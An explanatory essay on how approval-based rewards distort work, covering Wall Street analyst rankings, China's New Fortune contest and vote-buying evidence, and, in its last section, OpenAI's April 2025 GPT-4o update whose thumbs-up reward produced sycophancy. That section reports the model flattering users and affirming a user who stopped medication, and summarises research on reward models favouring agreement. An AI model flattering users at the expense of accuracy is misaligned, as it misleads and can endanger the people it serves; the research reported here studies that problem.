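The earnings estimators' advantage came from their "sell" recommendations, since their "buys" did no better than other analysts'. An analyst who forecasts earnings well may be quicker to see when a company will disappoint. The estimators' lead over the stock pickers disappeared when the researchers left out either analysts who had made more than one list or recommendations published close to an earnings announcement, so the order of the four lists is less certain than it looks from the percentages.

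Few large funds could have earned these returns. Kucheev and Sorensson found that more than 80% of the money in such portfolios was in the smallest 30% of companies, and a large fund would have trouble buying enough of these stocks without pushing up their prices. Most of the gain still came from choosing good stocks within each industry, which added 0.46 points a month to the returns on "buys" from analysts on any of the lists and 0.34 points to the returns on those from other analysts.

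### Why studies disagree about poll stars

Emery and Li (2009), in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?*, studied the poll and the Journal's list from 1993 to 2005. In the year after winning, the poll's stars made recommendations and earnings forecasts that were no better or worse than other analysts'. The Journal's stars forecast earnings about as well as others, but their recommendations did significantly worse. Emery and Li concluded that both rankings were largely "popularity contests".

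The label "popularity contest" fits the Journal's list less obviously, because its editors calculated scores from stock prices. Emery and Li's argument is about eligibility. The Journal's entry rules favored analysts at big brokerages who covered well-known companies, and factors related to recognition mattered most for getting onto either list. For analysts already on the Journal's list, past recommendation performance was the only significant predictor of winning again.

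Other researchers found that poll stars were better. Stickel (1992) found that analysts voted onto the All-America team went on to make more accurate earnings forecasts, according to *Are all analysts equal?* (Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues, 2004). *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2013) found that the stars' stock recommendations were better too. From 1994 to 2009, their "buys" earned an excess return of 2.81% over a month, compared with 2.23% for other analysts'. The gap was similar for "sells", in which Fang and Yasuda included "holds".

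These returns assume that the investor bought the stock the day before the analyst published. This is sometimes realistic for large institutions, which often hear from analysts before a recommendation comes out. US rules barred brokers from trading for themselves ahead of their own research, but not from telling selected clients about it first. When Fang and Yasuda assumed that the investor bought at the close on the day of publication, the stars' overall advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Only the "buys" of analysts ranked first or second in their sector were still ahead, by about 0.3 points a month.

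| Comparison | Recommendations | When the investor buys | How long the investor holds | Poll stars compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Yasuda | 1994–2009 | Day before publication | 30 days | About 0.6 points a month better |
| Fang and Yasuda | 1994–2009 | Close on day of publication | 30 days | Top two ranks' "buys" about 0.3 points better |
| Comparison of four lists | 2003–2014 | Close on day of publication | Up to a year | Worse |

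The holding period explains part of the disagreement. Fang and Yasuda found no difference between stars and others from the end of the first month to the end of the first year. A study that measures returns over a year therefore combines one month in which stars may be ahead with eleven in which they aren't. Buying after publication also misses the initial price jump, which accounts for most of the stars' advantage. The fund managers who vote may be best placed to profit from that jump, so they could have rewarded analysts for good recommendations that members of the public couldn't have made much money from.

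Emery and Li also used a different measure. According to Fang and Yasuda, they divided each analyst's average return above the industry's by the uncertainty of that average, which rewards steadiness. An analyst who beats the industry by 1 point a month, with an uncertainty of 0.8, scores 1.25. Another who beats it by 0.5 points, with an uncertainty of 0.25, scores 2, although the first analyst's clients made more money on average. Researchers using different measures could reasonably disagree about which analyst was better, even if they looked at the same recommendations.

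The period studied also matters. *Anatomy of the Financial Analyst Rankings*, which covers 1994 to 2001, found that poll stars' earnings forecasts were modestly more accurate. Emery and Li, whose data run to 2005, did not find this advantage. In 2003, twelve large brokerages paid $1.4 billion to settle charges that they had published overly optimistic research. Analysts' median pay fell from $230,000 in 2001 to $155,000 in 2003, and many experienced stars with good records left the profession. The comparison of four lists begins just after this. Fang and Yasuda found that voters replaced the departing stars sensibly, so the departures can explain only part of the weaker results.

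### Luck and regression to the mean

In 2012, the Journal named the top three analysts in each of 44 industries from a pool of about 2,000, or roughly 45 candidates per industry. If all of them had been equally skilled, it would still have published 132 names, and luck alone would have put the top analyst in each industry about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, on average.

A simple model shows what happens to such winners. Suppose an analyst's result for a year is lasting skill plus luck, which starts afresh each year. If $y$ is this year's result and $\bar{y}$ is the average for all analysts, the expected result next year is

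$$E[y_{\text{next}} \mid y] = \bar{y} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{skill}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{skill}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}\,(y - \bar{y})$$

The fraction of an analyst's lead over the average that should last into the next year is the share of the variance in results that comes from skill. If skill has a standard deviation of 2 points a year and luck has one of 8, the fraction is $4/68$, or about 6%. An analyst who beat the average by 20 points this year should expect to beat it by about 1.2 points next year. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even if the analyst hasn't become lazy or overconfident.

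The four lists show this pattern, with the largest falls among the analysts that the Journal and StarMine chose for their stock-picking returns. More extreme results tend to owe more to luck, and the excess return fell by 2.67 points a month among analysts the Journal ranked first, compared with 1.48 points for its whole list.

StarMine chose its earnings estimators for accurate forecasts, not for the returns on their recommendations. Those returns were therefore less likely to be unusually lucky in the award year or to fall afterward, which partly explains why they persisted. The 0.97% the estimators earned in the following year is stronger evidence of skill than the absence of a fall.

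Earnings are also a cleaner test of an analyst's work than stock prices are. Suppose an analyst correctly forecasts that a retailer will earn $3.00 a share when everyone else expects $2.80. The forecast gets full credit when the company reports, but the stock may still fall because interest rates rose that week or because investors had already guessed the good news. Kerl and Ohlert (2015), who combined winners of both StarMine awards, found that the winners kept making more accurate earnings forecasts after their awards but predicted stock prices no better than other analysts did. Chan and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Mikhail, Walther and Willis, which found that following analysts with a record of good stock picks was unprofitable.

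Even accuracy in earnings forecasts persists only weakly. Chan and colleagues ranked analysts by accuracy from 1984 to 2002, using forecasts made six months before each company's financial year ended. The correlation between an analyst's rank in one year and the next was about 0.08. It rose only to 0.09 when they used the average of the previous three years. If the relationship is roughly linear, an analyst at the 95th percentile this year should expect to finish around the 54th next year.

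Among analysts in the most accurate quarter, 21% finished there again the following year and 16% fell to the least accurate quarter. Chance would put about 25% in each, so good forecasters were better at avoiding the bottom quarter than at staying in the top one. Of those in the least accurate quarter, 30% stayed there. Chan and colleagues also found that star analysts tended to be more accurate, but the difference in cents per share was slight.

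Luck is unlikely to explain all of the poll stars' results. Fang and Yasuda found that future stars had a similar advantage in the year before their award, when the title could not yet have brought them more influence or better access to executives. The advantage also persisted after Regulation FD limited private disclosure. Voters draw on years of contact with an analyst, so one lucky year may affect their votes less than it affects a ranking that starts again every January.

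### Why forecasters may not report their best guess

A ranking can also change the forecasts it measures. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out what a forecaster should report when clients judge the forecaster's talent, and when the most accurate forecast wins a prize.

In their model, everyone starts with the same public expectation, $\mu$. Each forecaster also has some private information, which suggests a value $s$. The precision of the public expectation is $\nu$ and the precision of the private information is $\tau$, where higher precision means less uncertainty. The forecaster's best guess is a weighted average of the two:

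$$h = w s + (1 - w)\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\tau}{\tau + \nu}$$

Suppose investors expect a company to earn $3.00 a share, and an analyst's private research suggests $4.00. If the two figures are equally uncertain, each with a standard deviation of 50 cents, then $w$ is one half and the analyst's best guess is $3.50.

An analyst who wants a reputation for good information will shade the forecast toward what everyone already believes. If the analyst forecasts $3.50, clients who expect an honest forecast will infer that the analyst's private research pointed to $4.00. The analyst expects the company to report about $3.50, which would make that research look 50 cents off. If the analyst forecasts $3.25 instead, clients will infer that the research pointed to $3.50, which matches the expected earnings. The weight on private information therefore falls from $w$ to $w^2$.

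Clients will eventually figure this out. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no stable outcome then lets the analyst share all their information. In one possible outcome, the analyst reports only whether earnings look high or low. With the numbers above, clients would read "high" as a forecast of about $3.28 and "low" as one of about $2.72. These forecasts are unbiased on average, but they leave out much of what the analyst knows.

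A contest with a single prize has the opposite effect. Most rivals give some weight to the public expectation of $3.00, so their forecasts cluster around it. If earnings turn out near $3.00, many forecasters will be close and the analyst will probably lose to one of them, whereas few will be close if earnings turn out near $4.00. The analyst can therefore improve the chance of winning by giving up some accuracy to make a forecast with fewer rivals near it.

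Suppose the analyst has 99 rivals who all report honestly. Forecasting $4.00 instead of $3.50 raises the analyst's chance of being the closest from about 1.2% to about 1.9%. It also triples the expected squared error, so the typical miss (the square root of that error) rises from 35 to 61 cents.

Rivals can make the same calculation, so they exaggerate too. As they spread out, the less crowded places fill up and the reward for an extreme forecast shrinks. In a very large contest, the forecasters settle on a weight of

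$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2 + 4\nu\tau} - \tau}{2\nu}$$

on their private information. This is always larger than the honest weight $w$. In the example it is about 0.62, for a forecast of $3.62.

| The analyst's aim | Weight on private information | Forecast | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be as accurate as possible | 0.50 | $3.50 | 35 cents |
| Look well informed to clients who expect honesty | 0.25 | $3.25 | 43 cents |
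| Win when all rivals exaggerate too | 0.62 | $3.62 | 37 cents |
| Win when all rivals are honest | 1.00 | $4.00 | 61 cents |

Both distortions arise even though the forecasts are checked against outcomes. They also depend on a shared public expectation, because without one an analyst has no reason to move toward the crowd or away from it. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2023) tested the reputation model in a laboratory. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain in advance, as the model predicts, though some of their other behavior did not fit it.

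Real analysts seem to exaggerate their differences from the consensus more than they shade their forecasts toward it. If so, unusually high forecasts should turn out too high on average, and unusually low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies that found a strong pattern of this kind. This doesn't prove that rankings are the cause, since analysts who are overconfident about their own research would produce the same pattern. Forecasters who know they are talented may also exaggerate to show it, because better-informed people have good reason to depart from the consensus more often. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, competition and deliberate bias in one model that researchers can fit to data.

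Unlike the model's contest, the StarMine and Journal lists named several winners in each industry and combined many forecasts or recommendations. An analyst could still gain by taking risks, because when a list had three places, finishing fourth was no better than finishing last. StarMine's scoring also rewarded analysts for departing from the consensus, but only when they were right.

The remedy in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model is for clients to commit in advance to judging each forecaster by the size of the error, regardless of how rivals do. The forecaster's best strategy is then to report $3.50. Newspapers could publish a table of errors instead of a list of winners, but Ottaviani and Sørensen suspect that readers more easily remember who came first.

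## China's New Fortune contest, before and after votes were suspended

China's largest analyst contest, New Fortune, stopped for a year in 2018 after a scandal, so researchers could compare analysts' work with and without votes to win. The American poll doesn't allow that comparison because it has never skipped a year.

The financial magazine *New Fortune* started the contest in 2003. Bloomberg's *Scandal-Plagued Analyst Contest Halted as China Cracks Down* describes it as a hyper-competitive version of the *Institutional Investor* poll. In 2018, more than 1,500 analysts from 43 brokerages were due to compete for the votes of about 1,600 Chinese and foreign investment institutions, which together managed 70 trillion yuan ($10 trillion).

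Many brokerages tied pay directly to the ranking. An ordinary analyst with five years' experience earned about $75,000 a year, while a ranked analyst could earn $1 million or more. If the ranking accounted for the whole gap, a campaign that raised an analyst's chance of being ranked by five percentage points would be worth about $46,000 a year on average, more than half an ordinary salary. The voting institutions were also few enough that a determined analyst could court many of them personally. There had already been several scandals over bribes and other misbehavior in the contest.

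### The party video and the new rules

In September 2018, a video of brokerage staff at a raucous dinner with a client spread online. Founder Securities suspended two analysts, saying the video and related photos had severely damaged its reputation. Within days, 30 brokerages pulled out of the contest under pressure from the authorities, and New Fortune suspended that year's vote. The Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, blamed "unfair competitive behavior" in the selection process.

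The association circulated draft rules in March 2019. According to Bloomberg's *China Steps Up Clampdown on Analyst Rankings After Scandals* (2019), the rules would ban brokerages from linking analysts' pay to investor rankings and ban analysts from soliciting votes by email or on the social networks WeChat and Weibo. Analysts would have to enter the contests through their employers, who would choose candidates with "high ethical standards". The association did not propose banning the contests.

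It issued the final rules on October 8, 2019, and signed an agreement on fair conditions with eight contest hosts. Yicai Global reported two weeks later that New Fortune was accepting entries again. The magazine promised to hire auditors and use more quantitative criteria. Candidates or voters who broke its rules would face bans of up to three years, or permanent bans for corruption.

Most of these measures deal with how analysts campaign. An analyst could obey all of them and still win votes by giving fund managers better advice than the public gets.

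### Advice that helps voters and hurts other investors

Suppose a stock trades at 20 yuan, an analyst believes it is worth 17, and a fund owns a million shares. If the analyst publishes a "sell" and investors believe it, the price drops to 17 and the fund loses 3 million yuan. If the analyst instead publishes a "buy" and privately tells the fund manager that the stock is overvalued, the fund can sell at about 20 yuan to people who trust the recommendation. When the price later falls to 17, those buyers lose the 3 million yuan instead of the fund. The fund manager has a good reason to vote for the analyst, but the buyers have no vote.

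*Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2022) looked for signs of this behavior in China. It gives the American example of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst who publicly recommended technology stocks during the dot-com bubble while calling them "dogs" and worse in private emails. Blodget later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations.

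Private phone calls leave no public record, so the researchers compared fund managers' trades with their votes. They obtained confidential ballots from 2010 to 2016 for the magazine *Capital Week*'s Crystal Ball Awards, a rival of New Fortune. In each of 27 industries, a manager could rank up to five teams of analysts. The researchers gave a first choice 5 points, a fifth choice 1 point and an unranked team 0.

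Chinese funds disclose all their holdings twice a year, which shows roughly what they bought and sold in between. For each pair of fund and analyst, the researchers calculated

$$\text{WhisperSell} = \frac{\text{value of the stocks the fund sold that the analyst recommended}}{\text{value of all the stocks the fund sold in that industry}}$$

If a fund sold 30 million yuan of bank stocks in half a year, and 10 million of that was in a bank the analyst had rated a "buy", the measure is one third. The researchers left out any stock the analyst became more negative about later in the same half-year, since the public could have seen that warning too. This measure and its equivalent for purchases both averaged 0.30, so managers were about as likely to sell what an analyst recommended as to buy it.

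Sales are better evidence of private advice than purchases. A manager who buys a recommended stock and votes for the analyst may have had private advice, but may also have followed the public recommendation or reached the same view independently. Without private advice, a manager who sells a recommended stock disagrees with the analyst and should be less likely to vote for them. A manager who sells after privately hearing a more negative view from the analyst should be more likely to vote for them.

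Hirshleifer and colleagues found that it did. The average chance of being a manager's first choice was 5%, and moving from roughly the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure was associated with an increase of half a percentage point. The table compares analysts at the top and bottom of their industry on several qualities. Its last row comes from a version of the equation that adds the new measure.

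| Quality of the analyst | Difference in points from a manager (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Publishes more reports | +0.47 |
| Works for a larger brokerage | +0.28 |
| Makes more optimistic earnings forecasts | +0.18 |
| Makes more optimistic recommendations | +0.12 |
| Has better returns on recommendations | +0.12 |
| Recommended more of what the manager sold | +0.10 |

Selling against an analyst's public advice therefore mattered about as much as the returns on that advice, and much less than the number of reports. The votes also had financial stakes for brokerages. When a fund's managers ranked a brokerage's analysts one place higher on average, the brokerage's share of the fund's trades was about 3% to 5% larger the following year.

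The link between sales and votes was stronger where private advice should matter more: when the fund had little invested in the industry, when it already sent many trades to the analyst's brokerage, and when public information about the industry's companies was poor. If managers were correcting the analysts' optimism on their own, the link should have been strongest in industries they knew well. The link was also stronger in industries with many lottery-like stocks, which individual investors tend to favor.

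Managers also seem to have checked whether the advice worked. The link with votes was stronger when the stocks they had sold later did badly. A voter who relied only on the public "buy" would have had reason to punish the analyst for the same result.

### How the recommended stocks performed

The researchers then divided analysts' positive recommendations by whether the managers who voted for those analysts bought the stock on balance, sold it on balance or did not trade it. Each group contained about a third of the recommendations. Analysts were as likely to rate the sold stocks a "strong buy" as the bought ones, so a member of the public could not have told the two groups apart by the rating.

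From the day before the recommendations came out to the day after, the stocks managers sold beat similar stocks by 1.24%, and the stocks they bought beat them by 1.70%. Over the next 39 trading days, the sold stocks fell 1.37% behind similar stocks, while the bought stocks beat them by another 1.04%. The gap between the two groups widened by about 3 more percentage points over the following 180 trading days.

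An investor who bought every positively recommended stock after the initial jump would have trailed similar stocks by about 0.45% over those 39 days. One who knew which of those stocks the voting managers were buying would have done about 1.5 points better. Because the stocks the managers sold jumped and then fell back, Hirshleifer and colleagues think some investors, probably individuals, took the recommendations at face value.

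The stocks that managers did not trade also underperformed, by 1.04%, nearly as much as the ones they sold. The returns therefore support the claim that voting managers knew which recommendations to buy more strongly than the claim that analysts warned them about particular bad ones.

The timing is also uncertain, because half-yearly disclosures don't show whether a manager sold before a stock fell or in response to the fall. The researchers found the same gap after grouping stocks by their returns in the weeks before the recommendation, which makes it less likely that managers were just following earlier price trends. But managers may still have been reacting to price changes after the recommendation. They also do their own research, so some of the difference in returns may have nothing to do with analysts.

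Even if the private advice was real, it need not have been deceptive. An analyst might honestly rate two stocks a "buy" and tell a client that one is better. A fund short of cash would then sell the weaker stock to buy the stronger one, which would count as a sale against the analyst's advice. But public ratings in China did little to help investors distinguish between such stocks, since about 95% of the 123,097 recommendations in the study were "buy" or "strong buy" and only 0.1% were "sell" or "strong sell".

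Analysts have a commercial reason to keep their public advice vague. Hirshleifer and colleagues draw on a model in which an information seller does best by offering precise information to a few investors or imprecise information to many. A precise public recommendation moves the price almost at once, which leaves little profit for clients who pay for private advice.

In this account, the fund managers vote for advice that helped their own funds, not for charm or flattery, and they may judge that help quite accurately. The vote doesn't measure what the same conduct cost people who can't vote, so an analyst can gain votes by moving money from those people to the voters. More careful voters would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because they would be better at rewarding the analysts who helped them most.

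A results-based ranking such as StarMine's would count a failed public "buy" against the analyst but leave out the good private advice, so it could underrate the analyst's skill. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why studies such as Emery and Li's find little connection between analysts' success and the returns on their recommendations.

### What changed when voting stopped

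The 2018 suspension offers a different kind of evidence because the decision to stop the vote did not depend on how well any analyst was forecasting. In *Star Analysts' Voting in Emerging Market*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that analysts' earnings forecasts became less optimistic and had smaller errors when the contest stopped, and that both changes reversed when it returned. Their abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so the vote's practical importance could be anywhere from slight to considerable.

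The changes were larger among analysts at small brokerages and those who had been stars for less time. These analysts probably had the most to gain from each extra vote because they were less well known. The finding also fits the Crystal Ball ballots, in which more optimistic analysts got more votes. A fund that owns a stock can benefit when an analyst talks it up, especially if the fund is about to sell.

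Guo and colleagues also report that after the suspension, analysts made fewer company visits with managers of small funds. They continued to visit companies alone, so they had apparently not just cut back on work. A small fund pays little in commissions, so its vote may have been the main reason to bring its manager along. The researchers conclude that voting had become a "self-interest tool for fund managers" and pushed analysts toward biased reports and extra services.

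Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Analyst Performance and Star Analyst Selection*, studied the same suspension and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that analysts became more optimistic and less diligent while the contest was suspended, then less optimistic and more diligent after the reformed contest began. The quality of analysts' stock ratings improved during the suspension and again after the restart. They argue that regulators should improve such contests instead of stopping them.

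Liu and Zhou used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group:

$$\text{effect} = (y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}})_{\text{affected}} - (y_{\text{after}} - y_{\text{before}})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Suppose that before the suspension, contestants' forecasts were 20% too high on average and other analysts' were 15% too high, and that afterward the figures were 17% and 14%. Contestants improved by 3 points and the others by 1, so the estimated effect of the suspension is a 2-point fall in contestants' over-optimism. Subtracting the other analysts' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a bad year for company profits, which makes all forecasts look too optimistic.

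The answer depends on who is in the comparison group, because an analyst who did not enter in 2018 might still have hoped to win in 2020, and so might have changed behavior along with the contestants. The two studies could also have measured optimism differently, since analysts can be optimistic in their earnings forecasts, their stock ratings or both.

The suspension did not fully remove the incentive to seek votes. Analysts could still compete for them in the Crystal Ball Awards and another contest, the Golden Bull, and had reason to expect that New Fortune might return. When it did, it had new auditors, criteria and penalties, so a fall in analysts' optimism after 2019 could reflect the stricter rules instead of any benefit from voting.

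Guo and colleagues' findings on joint visits are the more convincing evidence that analysts were working to win votes, because they show that one service declined while similar work continued. It is still unclear whether the contest made forecasts better or worse overall. Apart from Liu and Zhou's finding that diligence rose, there is also no good public evidence of where analysts redirected their vote-soliciting effort once the 2019 rules took effect.

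### How the contest runs now

The New Fortune contest continued after the restart. Wallstreetcn's *The 2024 New Fortune Best Analyst List is out!* (2024) reported the results of the 22nd contest and called it the "Oscars of the Securities Industry". By then the contest had competitors, and its standing has since been disputed.

New Fortune published the winners of the 24th contest on December 2, 2026. By December 4, six brokerages had publicly denied entering, according to *未参加“新财富”评选却上榜 6家券商发澄清声明* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). One was Founder Securities, which had suspended the two analysts over the 2018 video. Founder and China Merchants Securities said the organizer had listed their analysts without permission and demanded that it take them off the list.

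More brokerages had joined them by December 5. A second article from Eastmoney (东方财富网), *多家券商发澄清声明：未参加“新财富”最佳分析师评选* (2026), reports that the brokerages cited the Securities Association's 2026 rules on outside contests when asking the organizer to remove their names. The award may still be worth having, since several local governments have used it since 2011 as one of their criteria for recognizing highly skilled professionals.

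New Fortune Multimedia runs the disputed contest, while New Fortune Magazine now organizes a separate one for the newspaper *Securities Times*. An industry source quoted in the first Eastmoney article said outsiders could easily confuse the two brands. The Crystal Ball Awards are also still running and opened their 20th edition in August 2026, according to 中金在线's *第二十届卖方分析师“水晶球”评选活动正式启动* (2026).

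The *Securities Times* announced that nearly 50 brokerages had entered its 2026 contest and more than 1,000 institutions had applied to vote (证券时报, 2026). It published the names of the institutions it approved, and voting closed on September 17. Anyone who registers under their real name can view the analysts' work on the contest's website, but only voters from the approved institutions can cast a ballot.

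## The GPT-4o update that added user ratings to the reward

In the analyst polls, clients' approval shapes an analyst's work through pay and reputation. A company that trains a language model can use approval directly as a reward. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks toward the reward. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

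### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI published the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. OpenAI updates a model by first training it to imitate good answers, then using reinforcement learning with a mix of reward signals. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like them. The mix therefore already contained both outcome and approval signals, though OpenAI did not publish how it weighted them.

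The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It's not entirely clear how new this was, because OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, describes using such clicks to teach models as a normal practice. Perhaps the clicks had already influenced training in some other way, and the update made them a separate part of the reward.

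The update also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured.

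Written instructions may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an OpenAI model designer said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, is a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. The thumbs data are therefore one likely cause among several, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates their effects.

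### How a useful signal can weaken another

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so these ratings can reveal problems that a fixed set of test questions would miss. But a user may also click thumbs-down because the model correctly told them they were wrong. Because training follows the combined reward, a new signal can partly cancel out an old one even if the old one hasn't changed.

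Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the existing reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one. Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cuts this lead by 0.6 points, because users enjoy praise. Another change to the reward also cuts it by 0.6. The candid answer stays 0.4 points ahead with either change alone, but falls 0.2 points behind with both.

The formula for a fully trained model in the first section shows how much this matters. If 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering and the penalty strength is $\tau = 0.25$, the results are:

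| Reward used in training | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Existing signals | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Existing signals plus either change | 0.4 | 2% |
| Existing signals plus both changes | −0.2 | 20% |

A developer who tested the changes separately would see flattery fall from 10% to 2% each time, and might reasonably approve both. OpenAI often tests small changes independently and then combines them. It also evaluates the combined model before launch, but in April those evaluations did not detect the problem.

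### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI checked the update with fixed sets of test questions, safety tests and hands-on testing by its own experts. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

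The model generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it, although the Model Spec discourages it. The company weighed the testers' subjective doubts against the good results and launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

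Approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a training reward and then as the test result that outweighed the experts' doubts. The A/B test was a poor check on the reward because it counted the same kind of clicks, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up through flattery would do well on both. A bank would have a similar problem if it paid analysts for client votes and then used those votes to judge whether the pay scheme had improved their research.

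OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of extreme praise. Georgetown Law collected several, including ChatGPT's praise for a business selling excrement on a stick. When one user described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them. These examples don't show how common such answers were.

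By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the updated model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

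### Why preference data can favor agreement

Researchers had warned about this risk well before the update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then predicted the workers' choices with the equation

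$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much people favor that feature when the others are held constant. For example, if A has more of a feature with a weight of 0.24, the chance of picking A rises from 50% to 56%.

The equation correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of what people preferred, but they also preferred truthful answers. Training on the data would therefore reward a model partly for agreeing with users and partly for correcting them.

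Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared the model's scores for corrections with its scores for persuasive, sycophantic answers that agreed with the user. The sycophantic answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

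To make the comparisons difficult, the researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. People who judged the same kind of pairs also tended to prefer helpful corrections, but less reliably on harder topics. These people had no internet access and did not hold the misconception, so the result may partly reflect how hard it is to recognize a well-written falsehood.

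Training on such a reward does not always increase sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues picked whichever of several candidate answers the reward model scored highest, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences are unlikely to be the only cause.

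A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the bias in human choices is fairly small and often harmless. It examined three datasets: HH-RLHF, a set of votes from the public voting website Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. An AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92% of test items, scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

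The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

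In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Rewarding agreement is sensible in those cases, but a reward model could still learn to favor agreement in general. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying, because someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may vote for the answer that agrees with them.

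Chatbot Arena's voters write their own questions, as do people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this makes the bias worse, because a person who holds a false belief then judges the answer that corrects it. The figures above fit this conjecture for moral claims, but the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and voters.

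Shapira and colleagues also worked out when training makes a small bias larger. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it a fraction $p$ of the time. With the same kind of penalty as before, full training changes this fraction by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over answers that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the average over answers that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger. If every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction and $\tau = 0.25$, a model that starts out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time. One that starts at 1% reaches only 7%. A model that reliably corrects a mistake to begin with is therefore much less vulnerable to a biased reward.

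To see how often real reward models have this bias, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger sets increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A reward model can therefore be good on average even though further training with it would make the answers to a large group of questions worse.

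### What laboratories have changed since

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction would still be an approval signal, though a user who followed bad advice might have discovered the consequences by the time they rated it. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Georgetown Law noted in July that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

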